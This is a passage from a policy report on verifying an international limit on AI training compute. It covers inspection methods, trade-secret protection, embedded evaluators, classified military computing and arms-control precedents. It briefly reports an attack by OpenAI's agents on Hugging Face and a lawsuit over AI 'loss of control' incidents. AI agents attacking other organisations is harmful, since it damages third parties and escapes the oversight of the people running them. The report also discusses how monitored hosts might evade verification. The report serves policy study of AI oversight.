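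A better compromise is to collect the detailed readings but keep them inside the host's building. The sensors and taps would send them to the guarded cluster, which would compare them with the declared work and release only a verdict through the host's outlet. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier provide and secure the machines in such a cluster while the host supervises their use and controls all outside communication. The verifier would still have the evidence it needs, and the host could concentrate its shielding and searches on one place. But the guarded cluster would hold samples of the weights and detailed records of power and traffic, so the host would have to protect it at least as well as the training cluster.

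## Protecting companies' trade secrets from inspectors

Taps and sealed records can show that something is wrong at a data centre without showing what. An inspector may then have to visit, and the company that owns the machines will worry that she will learn its trade secrets and pass them on. Foreign inspectors have visited chemical plants and uranium enrichment plants for decades under rules that protect such secrets, but governments failed to agree on similar rules for biological plants.

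### How long a secret stays valuable

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use the model at once | About eight months, until rivals have a model as good |
| Training methods | Improve every later model | Until others find or publish them, perhaps a year or more |
| Customers' data | Learn the customers' own secrets | Many years |
| Arrangement of chips and cables | Build an equally efficient cluster | Two or three years, until new hardware replaces it |
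| Research plans | Release a product first or hire key staff | Weeks or months |

The eight-month figure comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that Chinese models and models with published weights are about that far behind the best American ones. The other periods are rougher estimates. A stolen model can also remain dangerous after it has lost its commercial value.

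A company has different reasons to fear a foreign state, its competitors and its own government. A foreign state could use stolen weights without risking a lawsuit. A competitor might learn the company's training methods by hiring someone who had inspected it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, American AI companies worry that outside evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals.

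A company's own government might use an inspector's file to regulate or sue it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the US government already runs a de facto licensing system, using export controls to decide which models companies may release. A company like OpenAI would have good reason to resist a treaty that kept inspectors' files from the Chinese government but let any American prosecutor read them.

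### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses, so the convention opens ordinary factories to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They visited about 240 factories a year in the late 2010s. Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state can't refuse, but the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

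Managed access protects the host during a challenge inspection. Under the convention's Verification Annex, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only certain inspectors to an area. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for instance, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

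Governments tested the idea before they agreed to it. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections practically anywhere at any time. Britain then held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites, and several countries held trial inspections at chemical plants. The British trials suggested that a host could protect its secrets and still answer an inspector's questions, and by 1991 the United States had retreated from unlimited access. The limit on chemical analysis proved important. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told US senators about an experiment in which soil and water samples from near a rocket-propellant plant revealed classified details of the propellant.

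The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles confidential information. The OPCW may request only the information it needs, must classify it by sensitivity and should, where possible, store it in a form that doesn't identify the plant. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The director-general can punish staff who leak information and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity, but the OPCW itself is not liable for the leak.

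No company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through an OPCW inspection, which is encouraging, although a careful thief would leave no public record. In 2020 investigators concluded that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality over documents about an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. In 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. Both cases involved information the organisation held centrally, which is a reason to keep an AI company's records in its own building.

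The evidence is weakest for the most intrusive inspections. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence for managed access comes from trials and more routine visits.

### Centrifuge halls and the panels at Resende

Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. The centrifuge design is both a trade secret and a proliferation risk. The owner of a plant that makes reactor fuel could rearrange its pipes to make bomb material, so inspectors need to see the centrifuge hall at short notice.

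In 1983 six countries with an interest in centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on limited unannounced access. Inspectors would enter the centrifuge hall within two hours of asking, between four and twelve times a year at a medium-sized plant, and follow an agreed route to look for changes to the pipes. The two-hour limit gives operators enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to undo an illicit rearrangement of the pipes.

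Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels. It said it was protecting technology developed by its navy, but critics suspected it was hiding where the design came from. Under a compromise in late 2004, inspectors could see the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges but not the machines themselves.

Inspectors could accept this because uranium doesn't disappear. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, 0.711 per cent of which is uranium-235. If the product contains 4 per cent and the waste 0.3 per cent, the plant must produce 11.1 tonnes of product and 88.9 tonnes of waste. Inspectors can check these amounts without knowing how a centrifuge works. They can weigh and sample the containers, and look at the pipes to help rule out a hidden inlet or outlet.

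A data centre also has inlets and outlets, its power lines and network cables, which inspectors could trace while the host covered everything in between. But computation produces no material to weigh, and the same electricity can run a permitted job or a forbidden one. Inspectors using the method that worked at Resende could therefore confirm how busy the chips were, but not what they were doing.

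### Why the biological protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have introduced declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. The American delegate, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and said that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

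War on the Rocks lists commercial confidentiality among the causes of the failure, alongside biodefence and export controls. The American pharmaceutical industry had opposed routine visits. But European governments that also had large drug companies were willing to accept the draft, so confidentiality alone probably wouldn't have caused the failure. It was more damaging when combined with the doubt that inspections would detect violations, because a company has little reason to risk its secrets for an inspection that won't find anything.

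The doubt had a physical basis because, as War on the Rocks points out, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Taking samples also put biological companies at greater risk than most chemical companies, because a few cells of a production strain can be grown into a working copy. Model weights have the same property, so an AI treaty should forbid inspectors from removing any sample of a model, however small.

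### A managed visit to a data centre

Suppose a host's job register lists 15,000 of the 30,000 H100s at a site as idle for 100 days, but grid records show that the site drew nearly its full 30 megawatts throughout. At the working speed assumed earlier, the 15,000 chips could have performed 5.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than half the treaty's limit. The host says that the chips were running a finished model for a customer it is not allowed to name, and that someone forgot to enter the job. If the customer were a defence ministry, rules on classified work would also apply. The inspector has to find out whether the chips were training a model.

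Short notice would not help the inspector much, because an operator can stop a job and delete its logs in seconds. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the suspected site. Even the two hours allowed at an enrichment plant would be far too long here. The inspector must rely on evidence fixed before she asked to come, such as the hashes that taps on the network cables sent out during the 100 days.

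| What the host may protect | How | What it must offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| The cabling behind the racks | Covers it | A view of serial numbers and seals on racks that the inspector picks |
| Screens, whiteboards and papers | Logs off or removes them | The repair and power records for the 100 days |
| The customer's name, prompts and answers | Withholds them | Random samples for the guarded cluster to rerun and compare with the taps' hashes |
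| The model's weights and architecture | Keeps them inside the guarded cluster | Proof that the weights stayed the same throughout the job |
| Unrelated knowledge of its staff | Has a lawyer attend interviews | A signed answer from the company to any question about the 100 days |

An inspector may ask how many chips had power, which cables leave the hall and why a job was left out of the register, but not about the company's next model or a customer's business. If the host covers the 200 racks in a hall, she can choose 20 at random to inspect. If the host had replaced the chips in 20 of the 200 racks, she would have an 89 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them.

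A rack looks the same whatever it is running, so the guarded cluster's reruns have to show what the chips were computing. Reinforcement learning could complicate this because most of its work is producing answers, much like serving a customer. But the chips would regularly need new weights, about a terabyte each time for a model with 500 billion weights, and taps could detect those transfers.

At the end of an inspection, the host reads the draft report and may ask the inspector to leave out secrets unrelated to the suspicion. The inspector then reports whether the evidence resolved the suspicion. A host may refuse one kind of proof and offer another, but if it refuses every kind, the inspector notes this in the report.

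The Institute for Progress suggests that a trusted AI system could do some of this work. It would read the host's sensitive records, report only whether the host had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. But the Institute says that none of the verification technologies it describes is mature. Recent experience with AI analysis is also discouraging. When researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A human would have to check an AI inspector's verdict, and would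 need to see at least some of the host's records to do so.

### Warrants, property and liability

A treaty can't by itself give inspectors the right to enter a private building. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to allow the greatest possible access, but lets it take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them. The US law implementing the convention therefore provides for warrants. An AI treaty would need similar laws, with judges available at short notice, or a company could delay an inspection until the evidence was gone.

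China would need legislation as well. Its 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and the government might apply the same rule to treaty inspectors.

Trade secrets can also be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses a company's secrets after promising confidentiality. The OPCW accepts no liability for harm done by international inspectors, but the American chemical weapons law lets companies claim against the United States for it, and the government can then try to recover the money from those responsible.

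Compensation would be harder to arrange for AI. A company would have to show that its rival's new model came from a leak rather than the rival's own research, and copying a file leaves the original in place. The damage could also run to hundreds of millions of dollars. The OPCW's five-year secrecy rule would outlast most of the secrets in the table above, but it would deter only people a court could reach. A treaty could add the convention's rule that a state may reject individual inspectors in advance.

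### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see

By late 2026, two leading American developers had begun voluntarily admitting outside evaluators, called "embedded" because they work inside the company. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

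Anthropic and OpenAI took a more restrictive position earlier in the negotiations. As recently as 5 October, both sought strict control over publication, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

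Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research at OpenAI show the limits the companies set on outside evaluators' access.

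| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators may see | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What stays off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talks with staff | Much as with a colleague, except on those subjects | With approved staff; OpenAI must know about substantive talks with others |
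| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Critics said that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but called it weaker than the pledge. The criticism about access is fair, though OpenAI did offer some evaluators source code and training data, which a treaty inspector would probably never see.

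One of Apollo's terms could work well in a treaty. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An engineer's careless remark therefore doesn't become public, but the company can't hide that it declined to confirm something.

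Vague terms tend to cause disputes, as they did over missile telemetry. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means. A company and an evaluator can also disagree in good faith, because a detail that helps to judge a model's risk may be valuable to a rival. But METR (2025) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found the redactions justified on balance.

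Evaluators have to guard what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR depends on an invitation. Reuters reports that when METR and Redwood wrote about the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents. They said OpenAI's edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

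The pledges are therefore only modest evidence that companies would accept treaty inspectors. They show that companies will share a great deal with people they have chosen, who are bound by contract and subject to the same courts. A treaty inspector might come from a rival state, but would need to know much less. An embedded evaluator needs a broad view of how the company built a model to judge whether it is dangerous. In the running example, the only questions are whether a run was declared and how large it was. Even this involves a secret, since Anthropic considers information about its computing commercially sensitive. This is another reason to release only a verdict and not the run's total computing.

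### The dispute over copied models

American companies would be asked to trust this system while their government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's AI unit, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, more capable one, and developers often do this with their own models. China calls the accusations unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

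The United States and China distrust each other's AI models. MacCarthy reports that the State Department told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models, while Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models, saying that flaws in them allowed American surveillance.

The Institute for Progress considers commercial and geopolitical concerns about sharing AI research metrics "manageable", because most leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry-wide metrics. These include the general relationship between computing power and capability, and how much different kinds of training contribute to progress. The Institute makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, and it opposes a legal duty to publish the metrics.

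The Institute also wants individual companies to publish how they divide their computing between training, experiments and serving customers. It justifies this with a different argument, that the public interest outweighs the commercial harm. A laboratory could accept the first argument and reject the second, since a rival may know how the industry works without knowing how that laboratory divides its computing. The Institute offers no test of how much a rival could learn from either kind of figure.

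The Institute's position is compatible with alarm about distillation, and its full list of recommendations includes government help against hostile distillation. Fist, Khan and colleagues make the same case for disclosure in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Someone who distils a model needs its answers, which he can buy as a customer, and gains almost nothing from learning that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations. Refusing treaty inspections would therefore not stop the copying. Inspectors who could read prompts and answers would pose a risk, because a copier wants those records.

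A treaty could also try to settle the accusations, but the Straits Times notes that the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence. A guarded cluster could compare past answers from an American company's models with a Chinese company's training data and report only whether it found many matches. This would catch direct copying but would be much less effective if the company had rewritten the answers first. An honest company's training data might also contain many matches, because users post AI-written text on the public internet.

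## Classified military and intelligence computing

When an unregistered job turns out to belong to a defence ministry, the company that ran it can't simply let an inspector see the work. The secrets belong to the state, which may imprison an employee who reveals them, and a leak could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. A rival state would especially want to check this kind of computing, because a government planning a forbidden training run could use existing secrecy rules to hide it.

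### Commercial models on secret networks

Most public information about classified AI computing concerns the United States. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia, to deploy their AI on its classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Oracle became the eighth. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle's government cloud also supports top-secret work and special access programmes, some of which are so sensitive that the government doesn't admit they exist.

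The Pentagon has changed AI suppliers quickly. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) cites a senior official who said that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work on Anthropic's models to other companies' models. A treaty that required a hash of every model in use would have revealed to a rival when each network switched models.

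These agreements are mainly about using finished models, but training may follow. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of commercial models on secret data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would rarely see it. Even a small amount of such training could matter to a treaty. Fine-tuning a model with 500 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3 per cent of the 10^26 limit in the running example. If the company had already used 9.98 × 10^25 operations to create the model, this fine-tuning would put the secret copy over the limit.

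### Government clusters and shared sites

El Capitan, a supercomputer at the nuclear weapons design laboratory Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), is the best-documented secret machine. LLNL (2024) says that it will support work on two new warheads and on AI assistants "trained on classified data". LLNL's *LC systems summary* lists it under the classified network, but LLNL publishes its number of chips, 46,080, and its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.8 × 10^19 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 159 days. Even if nobody outside noticed the run, the weapons designers would lose their main computer for those five months.

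Much larger clusters are planned. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the US government to its top-secret, secret and less restricted cloud regions. If a tenth of that power went to classified AI chips, it could run about 130,000 H100s, enough to complete a threshold run in 22 days.

The US Army is also bringing commercial data centres onto its bases. *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army) names Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah as sites. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers on at least 4 bases* (Nieberg, 2026) explains that private companies would pay for and run the buildings, and the Army would get access to computing power in return for the land. In November 2026 the Army offered land on nine other bases, according to *Map shows Army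 bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026).

These plans would make inspection harder. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, but Dugway is where the Army tests defences against chemical and biological weapons. An inspector visiting a commercial cluster there would have to cross one of the country's most sensitive sites. Cook adds that the Army wants power plants alongside the data centres and will reject proposals for data centres alone. A site that generates its own electricity leaves no grid records for a verifier to compare with its declarations.

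However, two of the nine bases have hosted foreign inspectors before. OPCW inspectors watched the Army destroy its chemical weapons at Blue Grass in Kentucky and Pine Bluff in Arkansas.

### What a count of secret chips could reveal

Livermore's openness shows that a government may be willing to publish a chip count when the number is impressive and reveals little about the work. An intelligence agency's chip count can reveal more. Suppose an agency reports 500 H100s at a listening station and analyses intercepted calls there with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, so at the working speed assumed earlier the station can process at most a million tokens a second. An hour of speech is about 12,000 tokens, so the station can process at most about seven million hours of calls a day. A rival that knew the agency intercepted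 far more than that could conclude that the model did not process most of the rival's own calls.

Changes in the count would also reveal information. A rise from 500 chips to 5,000 in a year would suggest that experimental use had become routine. A single national total for all secret chips would hide the individual sites, but it would still show how quickly the armed forces were expanding their computing.

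### Four ways to treat secret computing

| Arrangement | What the verifier receives | Strongest case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | Armed forces have little reason to oppose the treaty | A state can move a forbidden run onto an exempt network |
| Capped exempt pool | The number and type of exempt chips | A small pool needs years to complete a threshold run | Armed forces want more chips than a safe cap allows |
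| Verdict only | One answer for each period | It covers secret work without showing it | A secret network must accept equipment that a rival trusts |
| Managed access at the perimeter | Counts, power readings and a view of the cables | It uses familiar methods | It can't show what the chips are computing |

Lawmakers have so far tended to exempt military and national security uses of AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers systems sold for both civilian and military use, and military systems later put to civilian use. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence. It also lets states exclude activities that protect their national security interests, provided these activities respect international law.

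A military exemption does less damage to those laws than it would to a treaty between rivals. The AI Act still protects people from unsafe civilian products even when it doesn't cover military systems, but a treaty limit on training is worth much less if either side can exceed it in a building the other isn't allowed to ask about. The best argument for an exemption is that the Pentagon gets its most capable models from companies, so checks on commercial training would cover most of what it uses. That argument will weaken if training moves to classified data centres, and an exemption would give states a reason to move it there.

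The treaty proposals mostly avoid fully exempting classified computing. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and spy agencies will use AI and that a treaty might have to govern even very sensitive uses. Baker and colleagues include limits on military use among the rules a treaty might contain, but their approach covers only large-scale computing, so a small secret cluster would escape oversight, whoever owned it.

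*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and allow no group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The chip limit fits the training limits well, because 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. The chip limit would also rule out any exempt pool large enough to be useful to an army. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information, but they accept that risk because they consider an unrestrained race more dangerous.

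### Submarine fuel outside safeguards

Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for an exemption with conditions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must put their nuclear material under IAEA inspection, but the treaty doesn't forbid them to power submarines with it. An inspector who followed the fuel on board would learn about the reactor and the submarine's movements. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, therefore lets a state withdraw material from inspection for uses like this.

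Under paragraph 14, the state tells the IAEA what kind of activity the material is for, confirms that the activity breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use, and commits not to make weapons from the material. The two then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and safeguards resume as soon as it returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the timing and reporting, but it doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

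The clause went unused for decades, but Australia and Brazil have since made plans to which it would apply. Under the AUKUS partnership, the United States and Britain intend to supply Australia with reactors that contain weapons-grade uranium and stay welded shut for the life of the submarine. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and in 2023 it opened talks with the IAEA on an arrangement. China objects that the clause was never meant for weapons-grade material supplied by nuclear-armed states.

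Brazil is developing its own submarine, with less enriched fuel that it will make itself. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, provides for "special procedures" for naval fuel, and Brazil began discussing them with the IAEA in 2022. Brazil's case is harder in one respect, because the uranium has to pass through Brazilian factories before it enters a sealed reactor, and the IAEA will want to know exactly where its inspections stop and start again.

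An AI treaty could copy much of paragraph 14. A state would announce that it was moving a certain number of chips into secret work, promise not to use them for a threshold run, and report the total. But while uranium can be measured again when it comes back from a submarine, chips returned from secret work show no trace of what they did, and the resulting model can be carried out on a disk. The treaty would therefore also need a rule for models. It could treat any model that left the exempt pool as having already used up the whole limit, as it would other weights of unknown origin.

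### How large an exempt pool could be

The following table shows what pools of different sizes could do at the working speed assumed earlier, 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second.

| Exempt chips | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 8 years |
| 2,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| 5,000 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 19 months |
| 20,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 145 days |

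Negotiators could also start from the amount of secret computation they can tolerate. Suppose they want the pool to complete no more than 5 × 10^25 operations, half the limit, in two years. One chip performs 2.5 × 10^22 operations in that time, so the pool could have about 2,000 chips. A cautious verifier who assumed the host could run its chips at peak speed would allow only 800.

A limit on the number of chips would soon be out of date. If new chips were five times as fast, 1,000 of them would complete a threshold run in 19 months instead of eight years. The cap should therefore apply to the pool's total speed, and the parties would have to agree on how to measure it. AMD, which makes El Capitan's chips, advertises about two and a half times the 16-bit speed that Livermore lists, and using AMD's figure would shorten the 159 days to about 64.

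The cap must also apply to the whole country. If ten agencies each had an exempt pool of 1,000 chips and could combine their work, they would need less than ten months.

The greatest difficulty is that a safe cap may already be too small for classified work. Two thousand H100s could produce at most four million tokens a second with the model in the earlier example. That would give ten thousand analysts 400 tokens a second each, which is plenty for answering questions but not for running large numbers of AI agents around the clock. El Capitan alone has about nine times the peak speed of those chips, even by Livermore's lower figure. The United States would have to put El Capitan under some other arrangement or insist on a cap so high that it no longer prevented a threshold run.

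### A verdict from inside a secret network

A device that released only a verdict would avoid this choice, provided officials allowed it on a secret network. In the United States, a senior official must accredit each classified system and take responsibility for the risks of everything connected to it. Few officials would willingly accept that responsibility for a device that Chinese engineers had helped design. The Pentagon also has wide discretion to exclude suppliers, even American ones. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over contract terms that restricted surveillance and autonomous weapons. A treaty would probably need a national law requiring officials to accredit the agreed device.

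Equipment that never changes would be easier to accredit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes taps that nobody can reprogram, so they would not need software updates or a new approval for each update.

Foreign-designed parts are a more serious obstacle. *A system overview* treats every chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it domestically, so its guarded cluster includes the verifier's own machines, which rerun samples. The host would have to load these samples into a foreign computer, and on a secret network they might contain an agent's name or part of a warhead design.

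The host could limit the danger by never letting that computer leave. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a cluster of 128 would cost around $4 million, and a defence ministry could afford to destroy it after a check. Secret facilities also tend to have the screened rooms, guards and searches that such a cluster needs. But the guards work for the host, so the verifier would want its own sensors or people beside them.

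For the running example, it might be enough to compare power use with declared work, in which case the device would never read a prompt or a weight. This would leave a larger margin of error than rerunning samples, since a power meter can't distinguish a training run from heavy use of a finished model. If the chips' power use suggested they had done more than 10^26 operations of any kind, the host would need another way to show that they had not been training.

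The verdict must then be sent out of the building. Secret networks often use a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that data can travel in only one direction. Security officers usually point it inward to keep secrets from getting out, which would also block the verdict. An outward link would let the verdict through, but even a short signed message could conceal an encryption key.

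A method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1979 would remove that hiding place. Before the host connects the device, the verifier stores two random 40-digit numbers in it for each month, one for "compliant" and one for "not compliant". The verifier gives the host a labelled hash of each number. At the end of the month the device displays one of the two numbers, and a clerk copies it down and sends it abroad. The host can check the number against the hashes before the clerk sends it. Both numbers were generated before the device received any secret data, so neither can contain a secret. The device can only show one number, the other or nothing, which limits the leak to 1.6 bits a month if the clerk always sends the number at a fixed time.

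Lamport's method doesn't stop the host from breaking into the device and stealing the "compliant" numbers for the coming year. The verifier would need tamper-evident seals or its own guard, as with every other device in the host's custody. A monthly verdict on the amount of computation looks feasible on a secret network, but a verdict on the content of the work would be much harder for the host's security officers to accept. No government is publicly known to have tried either.

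### Covers over warheads and racks

Under the last arrangement, the verifier keeps its equipment off the network and checks a secret hall from outside. American and Russian inspectors did something similar under START I. They could choose a missile and look at its front section to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. The host could first cover the re-entry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

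The treaty didn't allow the covers to hamper the count, but the two sides could disagree about whether they did. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russian covers, and the way crews fitted them, had sometimes prevented inspectors from confirming the number of warheads. New START kept the covers. It also said that when the host claimed an object was not a warhead, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that it wasn't nuclear.

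Counting covered racks reveals less than counting covered warheads, because a rack may hold eight AI chips or 72. Electricity use is a better measure. For example, if a treaty allowed 2,000 H100s in a secret hall inside a large commercial site on an army base, the parties could power the hall through a transformer limited to two megawatts, roughly what those chips need. Inspectors could check the transformer without entering the hall. The parties would have to lower the limit as chips became more efficient.

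Inspectors would also have to confirm that no data cables connected the secret hall to the commercial ones, since the host could otherwise use thousands of commercial chips for secret work. The Army's plans may conflict with this condition, because it is offering its land in exchange for computing power and would need such a connection if it wanted to use the commercial chips for secret projects. The treaty could require the Army either to declare those chips as part of the secret pool or to submit their work to the same checks as other commercial jobs.

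### Limits on training and limits on use

All four arrangements are easier to apply to rules on training AI than to rules on how armed forces use it. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after five years of serious effort, but that verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be "limited". A training run large enough to reach the threshold occupies thousands of chips for months. But a drone may carry its own chip and choose a target in seconds, so an inspector would need access to the weapon or its records. Those records could show an enemy how to defeat it.

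Evidence of military use also looks the same as evidence of civilian use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts AI with two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they emitted. Computing leaves a measurable footprint, but nothing measurable from outside shows whether a model will follow an order or escalate a conflict. A promise that humans will stay in control of military decisions, such as the one Trump and Xi reportedly made, therefore can't be checked by counting chips.

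*A system overview* describes the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. The verifier would have to examine the model's prompts and answers. In a military headquarters, this could mean reading war plans, even if the process were automated. To check a limit on training, the verifier needs to know only how much computation went into a model, which reveals little about where the host intends to use it.

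A training limit may still be harder for a general to accept in one respect, because it restricts the most capable models the armed forces can have in future. A rule on use may constrain them less, especially if nobody can check it and each side expects to ignore it in a war. Governments may therefore find rules on use easier to announce, but a training limit is the better candidate if they want a rule that a rival can check without reading their military traffic.

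## Why states refuse inspection even when they want the agreement

A government can want a limit on its rival's AI training and still reject the inspections that would make the limit credible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes such refusals to what it calls the transparency–security trade-off. If the verifier has enough access to detect cheating, it may also see where the host is weak.

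In principle, two states could negotiate the outcome they expect an arms race to produce and save the money they would spend on the race. They rarely do, and fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect everything. Coe and Vaynman built a model to show when a state would agree to such inspection.

### The model in two inequalities

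In the model, a host and a verifier repeatedly divide something they both want. The host can secretly invest in arms, and if it succeeds the verifier will have to concede more. The verifier can respond with war, sanctions or its own arms, all of which are costly. Under a deal, the host stays unarmed and the verifier gives it a better share than it would otherwise get. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the host keeps its promise if:

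chance that cheating comes to light × reward it would lose ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from being armed − cost of arming

Suppose arming costs the host 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, success would bring a gain of 60, and the verifier can offer a reward worth 10, which the host loses if caught. The expected net gain from arming is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, or half the reward, so cheating must come to light at least half the time. Success always reveals it, which covers 10 of the 50 percentage points. The other 40 must come from the 90 per cent of attempts that fail, so the verifier must detect about 44 per cent of those. If its own satellites and spies can do that, the deal needs no inspections.

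Otherwise the host has to open up, and a deal must also meet a second condition:

verifier's value from attacking an open host + host's value from shutting out the monitors and arming ≤ total value to be divided

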